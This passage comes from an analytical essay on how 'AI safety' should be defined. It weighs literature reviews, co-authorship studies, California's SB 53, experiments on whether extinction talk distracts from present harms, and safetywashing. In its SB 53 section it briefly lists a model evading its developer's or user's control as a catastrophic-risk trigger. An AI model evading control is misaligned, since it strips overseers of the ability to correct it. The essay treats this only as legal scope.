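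That doubt would remain even if the rules prevented a great deal of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini place questions of legitimacy outside AI safety, so Lazar and Nelson's concerns extend beyond the Safety Conception in this respect. The difference may be small, because the editorial describes "risks" to democracy, and damage to democracy could count as a harm.

### What safety researchers publish

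Claims about what the field has always been, or what its members do, can be compared with the published research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, in response to the increasingly common idea that work on AI safety must involve existential risk. They worry that this idea could exclude researchers who come to safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field covers, and make people who doubt predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

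The review started with 2,783 papers, found by searching two academic databases for AI-related terms combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and by following references from 11 influential papers. The database search ended on 1 November 2023. Removing papers that were not mainly about AI, did not state a clear need for safe AI, or applied only to a very particular use left 383.

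The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, for example when a program misclassifies a slightly corrupted image. Other groups dealt with deliberate attacks on models, poor monitoring, and agents that take dangerous actions while learning. The smallest group concerned "undesirable behavior" and included some papers on existential risk. A later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), says that only a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways of reducing risk.

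The review shows that a large body of research labeled as safety concerns the reliability of current systems. It is weaker evidence that the field covers social harms, because the searches had no terms for bias or fairness. A search for "robust" also naturally finds papers about noise and outliers. The result therefore resembles the Engineering Conception at least as much as the Safety Conception.

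The review also left out online forums and most preprints, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. This probably matters a lot, because a review that leaves out the Alignment Forum, a website where approved experts post research, will include less of the work by people concerned with catastrophe. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told the Stanford workshop that the community uses the forum as a substitute for a journal.

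A researcher's aim is also hard to infer from the system they study. Someone may test a method on a simple simulated agent because they fear what a much more capable agent would do. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that topics such as robustness to attack matter in both the short and long term. Their review also does not test their three worries, which are about how researchers, the public and opponents of safety measures would react.

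### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined collaboration instead of subject matter. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled a paper "pure safety" if it matched only their safety keywords, "pure ethics" if only their ethics keywords, and "mixed" if both. They then labelled authors by their papers.

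The main finding is that 83.1% of co-author links join two people from the same community. If researchers in two groups of similar size chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would stay inside a group.

However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers were mixed, rather than pure safety or pure ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of the links involving safety researchers, and 68.2% of those involving ethics researchers, stay within the community. These figures fit a calculation with only two groups. For every 100 links between two safety researchers, there would be about 36 between the communities and 77 between two ethics researchers, so 177 of 213 links, or 83%, would be within a community. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group. If they left them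 out, the 83% figure excludes many of the people most likely to collaborate across the two communities.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having very many co-authors, and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

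The lengths of the chains also give a less dramatic picture than the headline figure:

| Pairs of authors connected | Within 3 links | Within 5 links | Within 7 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are slightly more likely to be connected within five links than two ethics researchers are. If the labels were assigned at random, 21.5% of cross-community pairs would be connected, which is more than actually are, so there is some separation. But the ethics community is also scattered, so it is misleading to picture two tightly knit groups with a gap between them.

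### Why the two studies seem to conflict

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe AI safety as a varied field, while Roytburg and Miller describe it as one side of a divide. Both could be right, because a researcher can work on making current systems reliable without co-writing papers with anyone who studies discrimination.

The studies' methods also partly determine their results. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used one broad set of words for safety, so they were bound to find a mixture of engineering topics. Roytburg and Miller started with separate lists for safety and ethics, so every paper had to count as safety, ethics or a mixture of the two. Their safety list includes "explainability" and their ethics list includes "transparency", although researchers often use these words for similar work. "AI governance" and "sociotechnical perspective" are ethics keywords. A paper on how governance could prevent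 extinction would therefore count at least partly as ethics, even though Krueger would call it existential safety.

Neither study shows where the field's boundary should be. Even if every safety researcher worked on current systems, someone could argue that more of them should study catastrophe. A low rate of collaboration might reflect a harmful lack of contact, as Roytburg and Miller believe, or a sensible division of labour.

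*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) fills one of the gaps in the 2025 review by including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. It compares 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences, all published by July 2025. With preprints included, catastrophic risk was one of the subjects that distinguished the safety papers, while unfair treatment and the lack of any way to challenge automated decisions were mostly ethics subjects. Both fields were concerned with making models understandable, the quality of tests, and weak governance.

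A language model then rated how far each paper engaged with the other field, and put 95.4% of them in a category called "disengagement". A paper on a narrow technical problem may fall into this category because it has no reason to discuss the other field, rather than out of hostility or neglect. The ratings are also uncertain. At first, the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after the researchers read the model's reasons and revised some of their ratings.

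Only 59 papers substantially combined the concerns of both fields, and they concentrated on values and governance. None of them dealt with making models robust against attack, which about a fifth of the "disengaged" papers addressed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh excluded "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category, noting that it remains unclear what the term means in practice, so their figures don't measure how many researchers have taken up Lazar and Nelson's proposal.

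## The case for a field centred on catastrophe

The separation between safety and ethics research is partly deliberate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for well over a decade that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and need different names. Others also want a field centred on catastrophe but disagree about its boundary.

### How bad is a catastrophe?

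Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite several texts as examples of the Catastrophic Conception, and two of them fit it badly. One is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. It defines the AI safety problem as making sure that AI systems reliably act in ways that are "not harmful or dangerous", whether or not the systems are more intelligent than people, which is close to the Safety Conception. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote it as describing the problem as the possibility that advanced AI will threaten human survival or permanently disempower humanity. But the paper attributes that fear to "a number of prominent AI experts", and goes on to list more immediate risks such as disinformation and unfair decisions.

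The other is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a survey by Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021). It defines safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", which does not exclude other risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take "long-tail risks" to mean roughly catastrophic ones, but Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase for rare events with serious effects, which can be much smaller than a catastrophe. One of their examples is a self-driving car that meets a stop sign printed on somebody's shirt.

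Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, is a better example. He wrote an introduction to "AGI safety", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system with roughly the full range of human abilities. The worry behind AGI safety is that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read "AGI safety" as another name for AI safety. The term could instead refer to one part of AI safety, in which case Ngo had already given the problem its own name, as Yudkowsky recommends.

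Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, counts an AGI as safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. The bar is this low because Soares thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making disaster less than certain, and that anyone who could get the risk down to 50% for a very useful system could probably get it much lower. This standard applies to a machine and doesn't define a field. Soares would rather drop the word "safety" than have researchers settle for a harmless but useless AGI.

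California drew a very different line in SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that it enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a collection of AI policy documents, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Soares's threshold is 20 million times as many people. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

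- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

So a harm can be large and still fall outside the definition. If bad advice from a chatbot killed 100 patients over a year, the deaths would not count, because they would not come from one incident. The definition also leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, however many people it harms.

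A field centred on catastrophe need not have the same scope as a law on the subject. Legislators had to get SB 53 passed after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists many ways they narrowed it to meet objections. The law covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, partly to avoid burdening smaller companies. Yet the law's opening section states that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and research on those risks would still belong in the field.

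### Different problems, different experts

Yudkowsky thinks it wiser to consider different problems separately, such as stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, told Albergotti that people should be more precise, and that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

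This is good advice, but it does not show that "AI safety" should mean preventing catastrophe. If everyone named their own concern, people worried about extinction could say "extinction", and nobody would need the broader term.

Albergotti compares AI safety to the work of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects US workers from physical harm. The agency would be overwhelmed if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs, check product safety and cut carbon emissions. Albergotti concludes that no single agency or profession could handle every effect of AI, and that people who guard against nuclear disaster probably shouldn't also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of AI-generated images.

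The comparison works better for an agency than for a field, which has no single staff or budget. It also supports a different boundary from the one Yudkowsky wants. A workplace safety agency deals with crushed fingers as well as factory explosions, so its remit depends on the kind of harm, not its size. By analogy, AI safety would cover physical harm of any size, which is closer to engineers' traditional idea of safety than to the Catastrophic Conception.

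In reply to the general argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many catastrophic risks are scaled-up versions of harms that social researchers already study. For example, AI-generated propaganda can distort one election, and on a much larger scale it might help a government stay in power permanently. Dalrymple and colleagues also think present and future risks raise similar technical challenges.

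How much the problems overlap depends on the task. Filtering a model's training data can reduce several kinds of harm at once, but a test for biased lending requires knowledge of discrimination law, and a test for help with biological weapons requires virology. That is a reason for separate specialists, which any large field has, but they can still share techniques and belong to the same field.

### Who sets the priorities

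Another argument for a narrow field is that few people work on preventing extinction, and they should not spread their effort over lesser problems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that a broad field can still put catastrophe first if work on it prevents the most harm. Their answer depends on who ranks the problems.

Suppose a project would cut the risk of extinction from AI by a thousandth of its present level. A reviewer who puts that risk at 10% would expect the project to save about 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. A reviewer who puts it at one in a million would expect it to save eight. Even if both ranked projects strictly by the harm they prevent, the first would put this one near the top and the second near the bottom.

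Yudkowsky fears that the sceptical reviewers would win. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people who work on AI bias have been "very scornful" of extinction risk. Albergotti also reports Yudkowsky's guess that these people want to broaden the term "AI safety" to kill off efforts to prevent extinction. There is little evidence for this guess about their motives. But reviewers who sincerely thought extinction very unlikely would have the same effect, so people who want to protect work on preventing extinction have some reason to keep control of its funding.

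They could do that with a separate fund inside a broad field. A wholly separate field mostly attracts people who already think the risk is high, so fewer colleagues will tell them if they are wrong.

### Partisan disputes and political allies

A broad label may also draw safety work into party politics. One person who attended a 2024 meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti of a worry that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI", and that this would hurt work against biological weapons.

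In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger writes that this has largely happened. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology companies have conflated safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early safety work on language models made the conflation easier, because racial and gender bias were among its main targets. Krueger is not sure how well the tactic has worked. Nelson replied to Albergotti that addressing the social harms on Nelson's list, such as fraud against older people, has some support from both parties in every case. A broad field might therefore be less divisive than critics expect, though its work on bias would probably remain the most open to political attack.

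Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that efforts to create a popular movement would make the policy debate worse. One reason, explained in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), is that if campaigners turn AI safety into an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's concerns, they may lose sight of existential risk, and legislators may leave it out of the laws they pass.

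Leicht's *The Flood* gives an example from 2026. Two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, published a draft bill that would have created a federal version of the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI and strengthened the federal centre for AI standards. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and one ran advertisements against Trahan that attacked the loss of state laws without mentioning the gains for safety. These groups had allied with unions and child-safety campaigners, most of whom, Leicht says, would never give up state laws for narrow rules on AI safety.

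It is hard to tell how much the alliance mattered. Leicht says the safety groups also expected a better deal later, and that the bill would probably have failed anyway. In *The Flood*, Leicht calls for a wider range of safety organisations rather than a single narrow movement, so that each can speak to different politicians.

The reply in Transformer is that existential risk has little popular support to lose. In a 2025 poll by the Seismic Foundation, it came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so its advocates may need allies to get it into legislation at all. CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete* similarly argues that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure and that people become more concerned when they hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs. Seismic co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent of the poll.

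*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports another Seismic finding, that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But it also says that a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded over a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back safety measures by warning of catastrophic risk. A message that fails to move the public may still persuade politicians, which supports Leicht's preference for relying on expert credibility.

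This dispute will not settle what AI safety researchers should study, because a union and people who fear extinction can campaign together without either changing what they work on. Unions, civil society groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic all backed SB 53, although it deals only with catastrophic risk. This counts against the idea that a broad coalition will always give up protection against the gravest risk when it negotiates. But the unions had to give up little to support SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish information, whereas under the federal draft Leicht's coalition would have lost the state laws it cared about.

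### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of a narrow field often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants (9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom).

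One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be, though not every experiment included all three ratings.

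The headlines about existential threats did make people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. Their effect on ratings of present harms was as follows:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
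| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change this large, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Only one result, an increase in concern, meets that threshold. The one decrease has a p-value just above 0.05, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce that decrease. Participants in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

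This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make people less worried about present harms. It is weaker evidence on whether the two compete, because participants could rate every risk highly, while a funder with a fixed budget cannot pay for everything. Reading five headlines once is also unlike years of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

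The experiments did not measure how talk of extinction affects research funding, which experts governments listen to, or which problems regulators take up, and these are the areas where the charge matters most. A ministry could stop funding research on bias even if the public stayed just as worried about it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, look at some of these institutional effects. They reconstruct the distraction argument as follows:

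1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public debate around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from that harm.

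For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, already dominated policy discussions, usually by playing risks down. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one risk could increase attention to others.

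They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but allow that some distraction is possible. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might seem a priority to someone concerned with present harms and useless to someone concerned with extinction. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not fully independent of the people it defends.

They show more convincingly that critics lack evidence than that no distraction occurs. They cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations, but those organisations might have received more if nobody had talked about extinction. They also argue that politicians were not preoccupied with the future, because California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic risk while the state passed new laws on deepfakes. California's enactment of SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, a year later weakens that example,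 though it does not show that legislators would otherwise have passed a law about bias.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means using the word "safety" to look responsible without reducing the risks that matter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a catastrophe-only definition makes safetywashing easier, because AI companies can talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels suggest how this could happen. The lowest level, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, is for systems that pose "no meaningful catastrophic risk". A hiring program that discriminated against women could receive this rating, and a customer might wrongly take that to mean the program was safe in every way.

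Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that because researchers have defined AI safety poorly, companies can present ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. To see how easy this would be, they gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on safety tests matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and one near zero would mean they were unrelated.

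Ren and colleagues found that two common tests of "alignment" with human preferences had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1% with the capability score. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the alignment tests correlated with capability about as strongly as capability tests do with each other. This is not very surprising, since people prefer competent answers. But it means that a company could train a larger model, get a better result and announce an advance in alignment. The paper does not show how often companies do this.

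Ren and colleagues propose defining AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals that are measurably separate from general capability. Their definition differs from the Catastrophic Conception, because their survey of safety tests includes bias. It also conflicts with the Safety Conception, under which training a larger model could count as safety research if the aim was to reduce dangerous mistakes in medical advice. They accept that more capable systems cause fewer accidents, although criminals could also do more harm with them. Someone who holds the Safety Conception could reply that training the larger model belongs in the field but deserves little of its money, because the company developing it would have done so anyway.

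Narrowing the field to catastrophe would not solve this problem, since a company could just as easily say that it needed a more capable model to prevent a pandemic. A more direct remedy is to punish false claims. SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The rule does not cover false statements about bias.
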